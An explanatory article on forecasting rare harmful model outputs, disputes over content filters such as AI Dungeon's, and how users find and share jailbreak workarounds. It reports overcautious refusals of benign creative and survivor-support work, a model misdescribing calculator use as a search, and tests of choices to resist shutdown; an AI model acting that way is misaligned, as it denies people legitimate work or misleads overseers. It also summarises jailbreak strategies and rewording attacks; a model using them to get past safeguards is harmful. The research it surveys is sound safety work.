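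The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies, and under the other two the line would generally curve. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for a model's loss. They suggest that drawing more requests and keeping the worst is a little like training for longer, so the worst request should improve along a similar curve. The analogy is loose, and a better reason to trust the line is how well it predicted results.

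### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. They split the requests into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then used each evaluation set to forecast the worst request in a deployment.

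For comparison, they used a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set. The forecasts from the straight line were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. This is an important advantage because a forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. Converting the average errors to multiples gives:

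| Forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | 19 times | 330 times |
| Share of requests above a danger threshold, from 1,000 requests | 6 times | 11,000 times |

The bell curve does badly because ordinary requests determine its shape, and they reveal little about the most dangerous ones.

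Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the typical error was a factor of 47, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so such an error might mean forecasting one in a billion when the true probability was one in a million. That difference hardly matters to a single user, but a service handling a billion requests would produce about a thousand forbidden outputs instead of the one forecast.

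Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a model can calculate without generating any answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, though they covered at most 10,000 requests. Assuming that the worst request in the test was also the worst in the deployment would have given an error of a factor of about 3. When a deployment request had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test request did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

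The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might give an assistant for sales or medical work, then asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as resisting a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. A model's choice on such a question may differ from what it would do in a real task.

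### What the forecasts leave out

The same generator produced the evaluation sets and the simulated deployments, so the test requests resembled the later ones as closely as possible. A real developer would have to take test requests from past conversations or a trial release, and users may later ask for different things. Real users also notice what works and try variations of it, which the simulated users did not do.

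The line is also fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can shift the forecast. In the example with two measured points, if the most dangerous of the 1,000 test requests had an elicitation probability of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 2.1% to 0.56%. Fitting ten points reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Jones and colleagues suggest adding estimates of uncertainty, which their forecasts lack.

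No simulated deployment was more than about a thousand times larger than its evaluation set. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion means extending the line to a deployment a million times larger. Jones and colleagues expect this to work because the extra distance is small on a logarithmic scale. They may be right, but nobody has checked a forecast over that range, and a slight bend in the line would cause a much larger error there.

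### Measuring rare outputs with fewer samples

The method also needs elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of computation to measure by repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues sent 313 forbidden requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. With a single answer per request at a temperature of zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models without separate filters, so the figures don't apply to commercial chatbots.

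To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000.

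The researchers used this more efficient method to measure how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguard. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude, and in one case it went from about one in eight million to 28%. A developer who has measured the probability for one wording of a request therefore knows little about the probability for another.

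Measuring many wordings works better. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so most requests in the larger group closely resembled one in the smaller group. Forecasting the risk of requests unlike those already measured would be harder.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's parameters, which outsiders testing a commercial model don't have. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only the model's answers. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. With steps of one in ten, for example, the researcher finds the worst tenth of a set of random requests, generates more requests at least that bad, finds the worst tenth of those, and so on. Six steps reach a one-in-a-million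 event. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model produced extremely long answers. They tried this on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their requests were artificial strings of tokens, however, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

### Finding examples of a rare behaviour

A developer who wants to fix a rare behaviour needs examples of it as well as its frequency. Waiting for examples is slow, because a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 takes an average of 100,000 answers to appear once. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to get examples faster. The goal was a method that produces the behaviour often, with examples like those the original model would eventually produce by itself.

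To see what real examples look like, the researchers used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to generate a billion short answers, 50 million to each of 20 ordinary requests from real users. They searched the answers for seven easily recognised features, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins, and built 21 tasks in which the feature's probability ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. To pass a task, a method had to produce the feature in at least 10% of its answers, which meant making the rarest features about 10,000 times more common.

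No method produced examples close to the real ones using little computing power. Methods that give the model extra instructions or adjust its internal calculations need little computing power, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 answers, and their examples were still very different from the real ones. Training a copy of the model on real examples gave better results with more computing power, but it caught up with the other methods only after about a million answers, most of which were used to find the examples.

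In one task, the user asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the model used a particular swear word in about one answer in 18,000. A typical real example explained the idiom and included the swear word in the explanation, whereas one of the low-compute methods produced an insult aimed at the user and another produced obscene gibberish. A developer who studied only the outputs of those methods would prepare for insults and gibberish rather than for helpful answers that contain a swear word.

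Xun and colleagues also tried the low-compute methods on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and the examples were still unfaithful. On two more complex behaviours that only another language model could recognise, every method did worse than on the main tasks. The main tasks used deliberately simple behaviours and a simple model, so a method that does poorly on them is unlikely to do well in general, although it might still succeed on particular behaviours.

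### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI has approached the problem by making the test requests as realistic as possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways, then compared the results with its behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases in the GPT-5 series. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

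This is much more accurate than the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier because the behaviours were common enough to count directly. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

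Testing a model on realistic requests can still miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would mean 5,000 cases a day on a service handling a billion messages a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards, as in importance sampling. They add that this would still miss failures that depend on a new feature if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

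## Why are content filters disputed?

Pre-release tests miss rare failures, so companies rely on filters to catch them after release. But filters make mistakes too, and they enforce rules that some users reject. When the developer of AI Dungeon added a filter in 2021, players raised most of the objections that people still make today.

### AI Dungeon, 2019 to 2021

Latitude, a startup in Utah, released AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on an older OpenAI model and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

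Sexual content came partly from players and partly from the model. Some players valued the game for adult fiction, while others complained that the model brought up sex unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon to travel. Players also noticed early on that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. A Utah Business reporter turned off the game's optional safe mode and began a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom, and the story soon became extremely graphic. Safe mode hid suggestions that contained certain words. Some players told Wired that it improved the erotic writing because the remaining text used more euphemisms.

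In February 2021 Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder and chief executive, told Utah Business that the company didn't intend to police players' stories. It began doing so two months later, and Latitude and OpenAI disagree about who raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found players generating stories about sex involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's later account, says that Latitude noticed players publishing such stories and approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which it thought too strict about sex and fantasy violence for an adventure game, or build its own very quickly. Latitude says there was a real risk that OpenAI would shut it down.

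Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling players, who began to see an unexplained error message. The company said the next day that it was testing a system to prevent sexual content involving minors. By then players were collecting examples of innocent text that the filter had blocked, the best known being a reference to an "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word, and that it wouldn't let a mother in another story hug her children goodbye before work. Players also posted screenshots of text that the filter had failed to catch.

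Players share a filter's most absurd mistakes, so screenshots can't show how common mistakes are. But Walton told Vice that these flags were errors, and AI Dungeon's developer later conceded that the many false positives made it hard to write stories, even for players who understood the policy.

Many players were angrier about privacy. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Walton said this happened in very few cases. In the same week, a security researcher reported a flaw, since fixed, that had exposed every story in the game. He told Wired that he had downloaded several hundred thousand adventures and that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting explicit sex. His count has the same weaknesses as a word-list filter, but it suggests that the stored stories included much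 that players would not want a stranger to read.

Latitude also banned players automatically, and it wrongly banned some for forbidden text that the model had written. Players then found unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game, and Latitude says it later discovered that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data as well. As a result, the model kept producing forbidden text.

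Within about three weeks, the game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, was down to 2.6, partly because players had organised to lower it. Utah Business reported that the chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, grew from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before NovelAI had a product.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's mid-August announcement of a redesign. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to one of its own, slower models instead of stopping the game. OpenAI's filter was no more accurate, but its false positives disrupted play much less. Latitude also stopped reading private stories that month. It now says that players rarely have problems with its filters, but it has published no figures to support this.

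### Why most flags can be wrong

When forbidden requests are rare, a filter can classify nearly all requests correctly and still be wrong about nearly all of those it flags. If 1 request in 10,000 is forbidden, and a filter catches 95% of forbidden requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then out of a million requests it flags 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests, or about 0.94%, are forbidden.

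The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = bs / (bs + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of all requests that are forbidden, called the base rate, s is the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. With s at 95% and f at 1%, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Forbidden requests | Correct flags per million requests | False positives per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
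|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Catching more forbidden requests barely raises the share of flagged requests that are actually forbidden. If 1 in 10,000 requests is forbidden, a filter that caught all of them would raise that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would raise it to 49%. Some developers of newer classifiers report false-positive rates well below 1%, but when forbidden requests are rare enough, even a very low rate produces many false positives for each forbidden request caught.

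The company and its users can therefore both be right. The company could truthfully advertise that the filter in the example makes the correct decision on 99% of requests, though this figure is a poor guide to quality, since a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%. A user whose request was flagged can correctly reply that the filter's flags are almost always wrong.

Error rates for individual users can also differ widely from the average. If errors fell at random, someone who sends this filter 50 permitted requests a day would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful flag each day. In practice, a person who asks for recipes may never see one, while a crime novelist may see several in an afternoon because the novelist's permitted requests look more like forbidden ones.

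### Harmless requests in practice

No company publishes enough data to fill in the formula for its own service, so most of the evidence comes from users and outside researchers. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025, revised 2026) used a language model to sort 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps on Google's app store by topic. The model was about 91% accurate on a hand-checked sample. Reviews about content policy and censorship averaged 2.5 stars, while reviews of generative features as a whole averaged 4.2.

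The researchers then read a sample of the reviews about content policy. Users were dissatisfied in 55% of them and positive in 28%. The most common complaint, at 29%, was that the app had unexpectedly blocked a harmless prompt. Another 23% objected that censorship kept them from writing mature or violent stories, and 6% said that filters let too much through. The sample had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too large to tell which of the two main complaints is more common, but small enough to show that both far outnumber complaints about lax filters.

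These figures come from people who chose to write a review, and users whose prompts were blocked have more reason to write one and mention the filter than users whose requests all went through. The reviewers also decided for themselves what counted as harmless, and the researchers couldn't see most of the prompts. The study is good evidence of what annoys users but weak evidence of how often filters make mistakes.

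A test with known prompts avoids some of these problems. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) measured how well AI tools help people design interactive stories, using twenty kinds of task such as writing dialogue, inventing puzzles and drawing maps. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Over several attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts, one for a story progression, one for a set of game rules and two for puzzles, and the system labelled all four as forbidden cybersecurity content. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers used as a judge, also declined to grade another model's puzzle under two different sets of grading instructions.

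Five refused prompts are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers were not trying to measure one. The refusals do show that false positives persist in recent models, and that a filter can wrongly place a request in a category far from its subject. Fable 5 still finished second on the benchmark's main ranking, so an overall quality score can hide the problem. Some other models declined for a different reason. When asked to fill in a partly described game, they replied that they knew of no such game and didn't want to make things up. A user could easily mistake this reply for censorship, but the researchers fixed it by telling the models that their job was to invent.

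False positives can block serious work. Techzine describes an Australian developer, Jack Darcy, who was building a service to help survivors of sexual violence record their experiences and turn them into structured reports for legal use. He said a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked this material even though he had chosen the settings that allowed it. This is one developer's account, but a filter for sexual violence would have trouble telling a survivor's statement from the content it is meant to block, because both describe the same acts.

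### Adult and violent fiction

Some users object to what the rules forbid, and a more accurate filter would annoy them more. A company that bans explicit sex and has a perfect classifier would block every explicit story, including those by adults who write only for themselves. In the AI Dungeon case, Latitude and OpenAI agreed about sexual content involving children, but Latitude promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity, which OpenAI's standard filters would have restricted.

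Some players defended adult fiction because they enjoyed it and thought private writing was nobody else's business. One man told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies his wife didn't share, which he could do without being unfaithful to her. Another player, a survivor of child sexual abuse, used it to work through those experiences, because a player can pause or edit a scene at any point. That use is especially difficult for a filter because a survivor's story may contain exactly what the rules forbid. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, later made similar complaints about creative freedom.

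Companies have reasons to forbid more than the law does. A firm may not want its product to generate any pornography, may have many teenage users, or may depend on a supplier or an app store with its own rules. It may also want to protect the people users depict. In July 2026, a Google executive asked users what Gemini still did badly. According to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026), many fixes were on the way, but the limits on images of celebrities would stay.

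As a compromise, a company could let adults choose a looser filter, but it would first have to check users' ages. AlMulla and colleagues found that age restrictions and age checks had become a new source of complaints. Someone who wants to write erotica privately may be especially reluctant to provide an identity document.

### Political subjects

A filter on political material affects what people can learn as well as what they can write. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to track this over time. They chose 421 topics, of which 401 came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on censorship of the Chinese web. They matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, then regularly asked several models to repeat the text of each page and counted the refusals.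 They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier, for which a flag counted as a refusal. The figures are for the summer of 2025:

| System | Refused, all pages | Refused, topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |

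The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", so many of these refusals are probably deliberate, and only someone who rejects that rule would count them as false positives.

Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the flags from OpenAI's classifier. The classifier flagged a page on human rights violations in Turkmenistan and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. OpenAI says that neutral descriptions of violence in context are acceptable, so these look like ordinary errors. The effect still isn't politically neutral, because accurate accounts of wars, massacres and police abuses have to describe violence.

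GPT-4.1 has the highest refusal rate in the table, but it attributed 69.8% of its refusals to the length of the text, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the two models' rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, because they counted more than 380 instances in which GPT-4.1 repeated a text longer than one it had refused as too long. But even if length wasn't the real reason, the refusals don't show that OpenAI had a stricter political policy for GPT-4.1.

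Repeating a long encyclopedia page is also an unusual request. A model might refuse to copy the page on a massacre word for word and still answer every question about it. The audit is therefore better for comparing topics and dates than for estimating how often ordinary users are refused.

### Secret rules and unannounced changes

Users who disagree with a rule can argue about it if they know what it is. Players of AI Dungeon first learned of the new filter from an error message. One wrote on the game's chat server that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but people would hesitate to invest in a product whose restrictions could keep growing arbitrarily.

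Dai and colleagues found three changes that no company had announced, two of them through AI Watchman's regular checks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation classifier showed no such rise. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the increase represents four pages or fewer. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent of the models. Over the whole study, it refused 173 of the pages at some times and repeated them at others, compared with 62 for GPT-5 and 7 for DeepSeek in English. The rise could reflect a new policy, but it could also be partly chance.

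The evidence on abortion is stronger. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate in this category rose from zero to 20%, because it began to refuse the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". It cited dosages and potentially dangerous details of procedures. GPT-4.1's refusal rate reached 30% the following week. Dai and colleagues then sent some of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times. In the other 12 attempts, it did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the text. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used for comparison.

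GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had never refused that page in the regular checks. A page with a 75% chance of refusal would pass one check a quarter of the time, but three in a row less than 2% of the time. The earlier clean results therefore suggest a real change, and Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably increased. They have no proof of the cause. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that lets private citizens sue distributors of abortion medication, but the timing may be a coincidence.

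DeepSeek's responses about Taiwan changed during early tests, before regular monitoring began. In February 2025, the chatbot refused to repeat text from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, though it answered in Russian. In April, it responded to the request with different text, which called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. This was worse for readers who hadn't seen the original page, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing, but it would look like an improvement in a count of refusals.

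A model's explanations for its refusals don't reliably reveal the filter's rules. GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat a Wikipedia page, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying with attribution. GPT-5's stated reason for refusing to repeat the page "Tech bro" was that recent claims about real people couldn't be verified, yet it repeated many other pages with recent claims. A model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may have little to do with what caused the refusal.

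Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their filters secret, because anyone who knew the exact terms on a blocklist or the threshold of a classifier could more easily write a request that passes. That justifies hiding how a filter detects forbidden content, but not hiding what the company forbids. If a company announced that its model would no longer give dosages for abortion medication, the announcement would help few people get around the restriction, and patients and doctors would know to look elsewhere.

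### Who reads a flagged request?

The base rate also affects privacy. If staff at the company in the example read every flagged request, they would read roughly 105 permitted ones for each forbidden one. Nobody outside Latitude knows the real ratio for AI Dungeon, but its filter clearly produced many false positives, and each could lead an employee to open a private story. A survivor who spoke to Vice compared the change to learning that a hidden camera had been in the bedroom all along.

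But someone has to read flagged text to discover that a flag was wrong. Walton gave this as one reason for the reviews, and Latitude's automatic bans show what can happen without them. A company can reduce the conflict by making the consequences of a flag milder. A mistaken flag that only blocks one output does the user little harm, so nobody needs to read the story, but a human should check a flag that can close an account. Latitude eventually took the milder approach for private games, and says that no human now moderates unpublished stories.

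AlMulla and colleagues found that complaints about content policy in app reviews were at first mostly about trust and the use of personal data, and later shifted towards censorship and bias. Users may have grown used to companies storing their conversations, or stricter filters may have become a more immediate complaint.

### The case for strict filters

The strongest argument for strict filters is that wrongly allowing a request can do much more harm than wrongly blocking one. The filter in the example wrongly blocks 105 permitted requests for each forbidden one it stops. That is worthwhile if a forbidden output does more than 105 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A novelist whose scene is blocked can reword it in a few minutes, but a poisoner who gets a working method may kill someone. Most people would accept far more than 105 wrongful blocks to prevent a poisoning, but few would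 accept that many to prevent swearing.

The argument gets stronger as the number of requests grows. On a service with a billion requests a day, the same base rate means 100,000 forbidden ones. A filter that catches 95% of them lets 5,000 through, while one that catches 80% lets 20,000 through. Users who ask a company to relax its filter slightly see their own blocked requests but not the 15,000 additional forbidden ones that would get through each day.

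Many of the people whom filters protect never use the product. A woman whose classmate makes a sexual image of her, or a celebrity whose face appears in a fake advertisement, has no reason to review the app on Google's store. AlMulla and colleagues found far more complaints about strict filters than about lax ones, but their method could hardly have produced any other result, because it covered the people affected by false positives and missed most of those harmed by false negatives.

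Filters also protect users from the model. Some AI Dungeon players who wanted an adventure got sexual scenes they hadn't requested, and Walton said that several had sent him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. Wired cites a study in which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave five language models passages from the web to continue, and all five could produce toxic text. Many users want the company to intervene when a model behaves like this, although critics of filters often picture a company blocking users who know what they want.

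Weak moderation has already caused harm on social media. Dai and colleagues, who are mostly concerned about excessive refusals, cite research that links poor moderation on Facebook to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, in part because the company devoted few resources to smaller languages. They also cite evidence of child abuse and trafficking on poorly moderated platforms, and of harassment there that reduced free expression by silencing members of marginalised groups.

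The evidence from social media supports strict rules for shared content more strongly than for private fiction, because a Facebook post can reach millions of people while a private story in AI Dungeon reaches only its author. Latitude said that players were publishing the stories that first worried it, so the evidence applies to them. The case for strict rules on poisoning instructions doesn't depend on this evidence, because the instructions can do harm even if only one person reads them.

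Unpredictability is another reason to begin with strict rules. A company that can't predict everything its model will produce can start with a cautious filter, study what the filter blocks and relax it where the blocks prove needless. Latitude instead gave players more than a year of nearly unrestricted use, sold them subscriptions and then tightened the rules within days, so players lost something they already had. But a company that blocks a harmless use from the beginning may never learn how many people wanted it.

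Critics argue that strict filters mostly send people elsewhere. NovelAI, a rival to AI Dungeon, planned to use GPT-Neo, an open model outside OpenAI's control, and thousands of AI Dungeon players expressed interest within days. This is a serious objection to filters meant to stop determined people who have alternatives. But nobody knows how many of those players wanted forbidden material, since many had left over false positives or privacy. A company is also still responsible for what its own model writes when users can go to a rival, particularly if the model introduces the forbidden content itself.

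## How do users find workarounds and pass them on?

When a chatbot refuses a request, some users give up or switch to a rival, but many try again. In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 42% had seen it refuse a task, and roughly two thirds of those, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed, had then tried to get the output anyway. Half of those who tried had done so only once.

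Grosse and Ebert drew these users from a roughly representative sample of 3,270 adults, so the result implies that about 9% of British adults, or around five million people, had tried to overcome a refusal by then. Fewer had attempted a workaround in the strict sense, because the question also covered people who were correcting a mistaken refusal. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said they were doing nothing wrong and the chatbot had misunderstood their request.

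The questionnaire offered three reasons for trying: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information. Slightly more than half of those who had tried chose each reason, and they could choose more than one. About 32% of the men and 16% of the women had tried.

### Curiosity and play

Surveys can show how common workarounds are, but interviews give a better idea of what people do. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They began with the people most active in online discussions of the subject and asked each to suggest others. The participants included security testers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers also asked participants to share their screens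 and demonstrate an attempt.

Most participants looked for workarounds mainly because it was fun. One described spending an hour or two on a question he had not meant to investigate. Another wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters, but the model wrote a conversation about their feelings, which he found much more entertaining. Some set each other challenges, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. Others wanted something to post online, and a few hoped the activity would lead to a job.

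Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could quickly defeat a company's safeguards, so that nobody would think the company had its models under control. Another argued that a rude answer on the user's own screen hurts nobody, but that tricking a social media bot into insulting other people is a problem.

None of the participants said they wanted to do harm, partly because of how the researchers found them. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime has little reason to discuss it publicly or accept an interview. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal, and they defined the activity as non-malicious. The interviews therefore show that many people look for workarounds without harmful aims, but not that most do.

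The participants worked by trial and error because they couldn't see a commercial model's parameters or hidden instructions, and even the company that built the model couldn't have predicted how it would respond to a new request. One participant said his methods weren't a toolbox, because people know what a tool does, and compared them to a pile of unidentified powders and potions. Most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attempt. Few kept organised records, although many thought they should.

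Inie and colleagues sorted what they saw into 35 techniques, 12 strategies and five broad families. Language strategies change the form of a request. Rhetorical strategies use the kinds of persuasion and manipulation that people use on each other. Possible-worlds strategies describe an imaginary setting with different rules, while fictionalising strategies make the request part of a familiar genre, story or role. Stratagems exploit how the software works, including the randomness of its answers.

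Fictionalising is particularly difficult for companies to handle, because a novelist writing a poisoning scene may make the same sort of request for legitimate reasons. One participant expected approaches that depend on this ambiguity to last longer than those that order the model to ignore its instructions. The researchers also found that specific techniques went out of date sooner than the general strategies behind them.

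### From a refusal to a repair

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to insult his own football team, and it declines because its rules forbid insults. Sending the same request again is more likely to work if the model refused than if a separate filter blocked it. Koenitz and colleagues tested harmless creative prompts and found that repeating a prompt sometimes overcame a refusal, while in other cases they had to add context.

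If repetition fails, the student may try several versions of the request before one produces the insult. He posts a screenshot because his friends will find it funny. Some of them copy his text, and others adapt it to different teams or to another chatbot. People can now use the method without understanding it, and some of them may want to insult a classmate rather than a football team.

The company can read public posts too. It may train the model on the new examples, add them to a filter or rewrite the hidden instructions, and the student's text then mostly stops working. Somebody changes the text until it works again, and the cycle starts over. Participants in the study by Inie and colleagues saw companies block techniques from one week to the next. By the time the final version of the study appeared, many of the techniques they had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models.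 The researchers attribute this partly to how openly people shared the techniques.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured one such repair. They tested 55 workaround prompts that users had shared, combining them with questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. On a version of ChatGPT from March 2023, the prompts produced an answer 69% of the time on average. On the version OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, 39 of the 55 worked less than 10% of the time. But the repair worked better against known wordings than new ones. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

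Repairs can also affect people who have never looked for a workaround. One participant in the interview study expected repairs to make answers blander and more evasive. For example, if the company stops the student's insult by making the model more cautious about sport, an ordinary supporter may get a duller match report.

### Why a crowd searches more widely than a test team

Companies employ people for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail. These testers have an advantage over users because they can work before the product's release, see which safeguard stopped a request and keep proper records. But there are few of them, and people with similar training tend to have similar ideas.

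Suppose an approach would occur to only one person in 100,000. The chance that anyone in a team of 100 testers thinks of it is about 0.1%. If a million users look for workarounds, about ten will think of it, and any one of them can share it with the rest in a single post. An odd hobby or a second language may be enough to suggest something the team would never try, so these users don't need to be more skilled than the testers.

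This advantage depends on users working independently. If there are 1,000 possible approaches and each attempt picks one at random, 200 attempts will cover about 18% of them, and 10,000 attempts will cover almost all. But if 10,000 users all start from the same popular post, they may explore only a few approaches. In practice, people search independently until somebody announces a success, and then many of them try small changes to it. This improves that approach quickly but leaves others unexplored.

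Professional testers have learned from this public search. One tester whom Inie and colleagues interviewed said his team first used academic methods for attacking other kinds of AI. When the team turned to language models, it started over and did what people on Twitter had been doing for months.

A company also has a harder task than its users, because it has to close every route that matters, while they need to find only one. One participant, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, could not think of an attempt that had ultimately failed. That was in the first weeks of ChatGPT. Companies have added many safeguards since then, but they still have the harder task.

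### How can users tell what worked?

Because models sample their answers, a success after a change of wording doesn't show that the new wording caused it. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time, and 1,000 users each get a refusal, change the wording and try once more. Even if the changes make no difference, about 200 users will get an answer, and each will have seen the old wording fail and the new one succeed. If only those users post their results, readers will see about 200 apparent workarounds that had no effect.

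If one new wording in 20 raises the chance of an answer from 20% to 80%, a user who succeeds once with a new wording has only a 17% probability of having found one that helps. After three successes in a row, the probability is 77%. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. To tell reliably whether a wording has doubled the chance of an answer from 20% to 40%, a user would need to try the old and new wordings about 80 times each, far more than most people would in 15 minutes.

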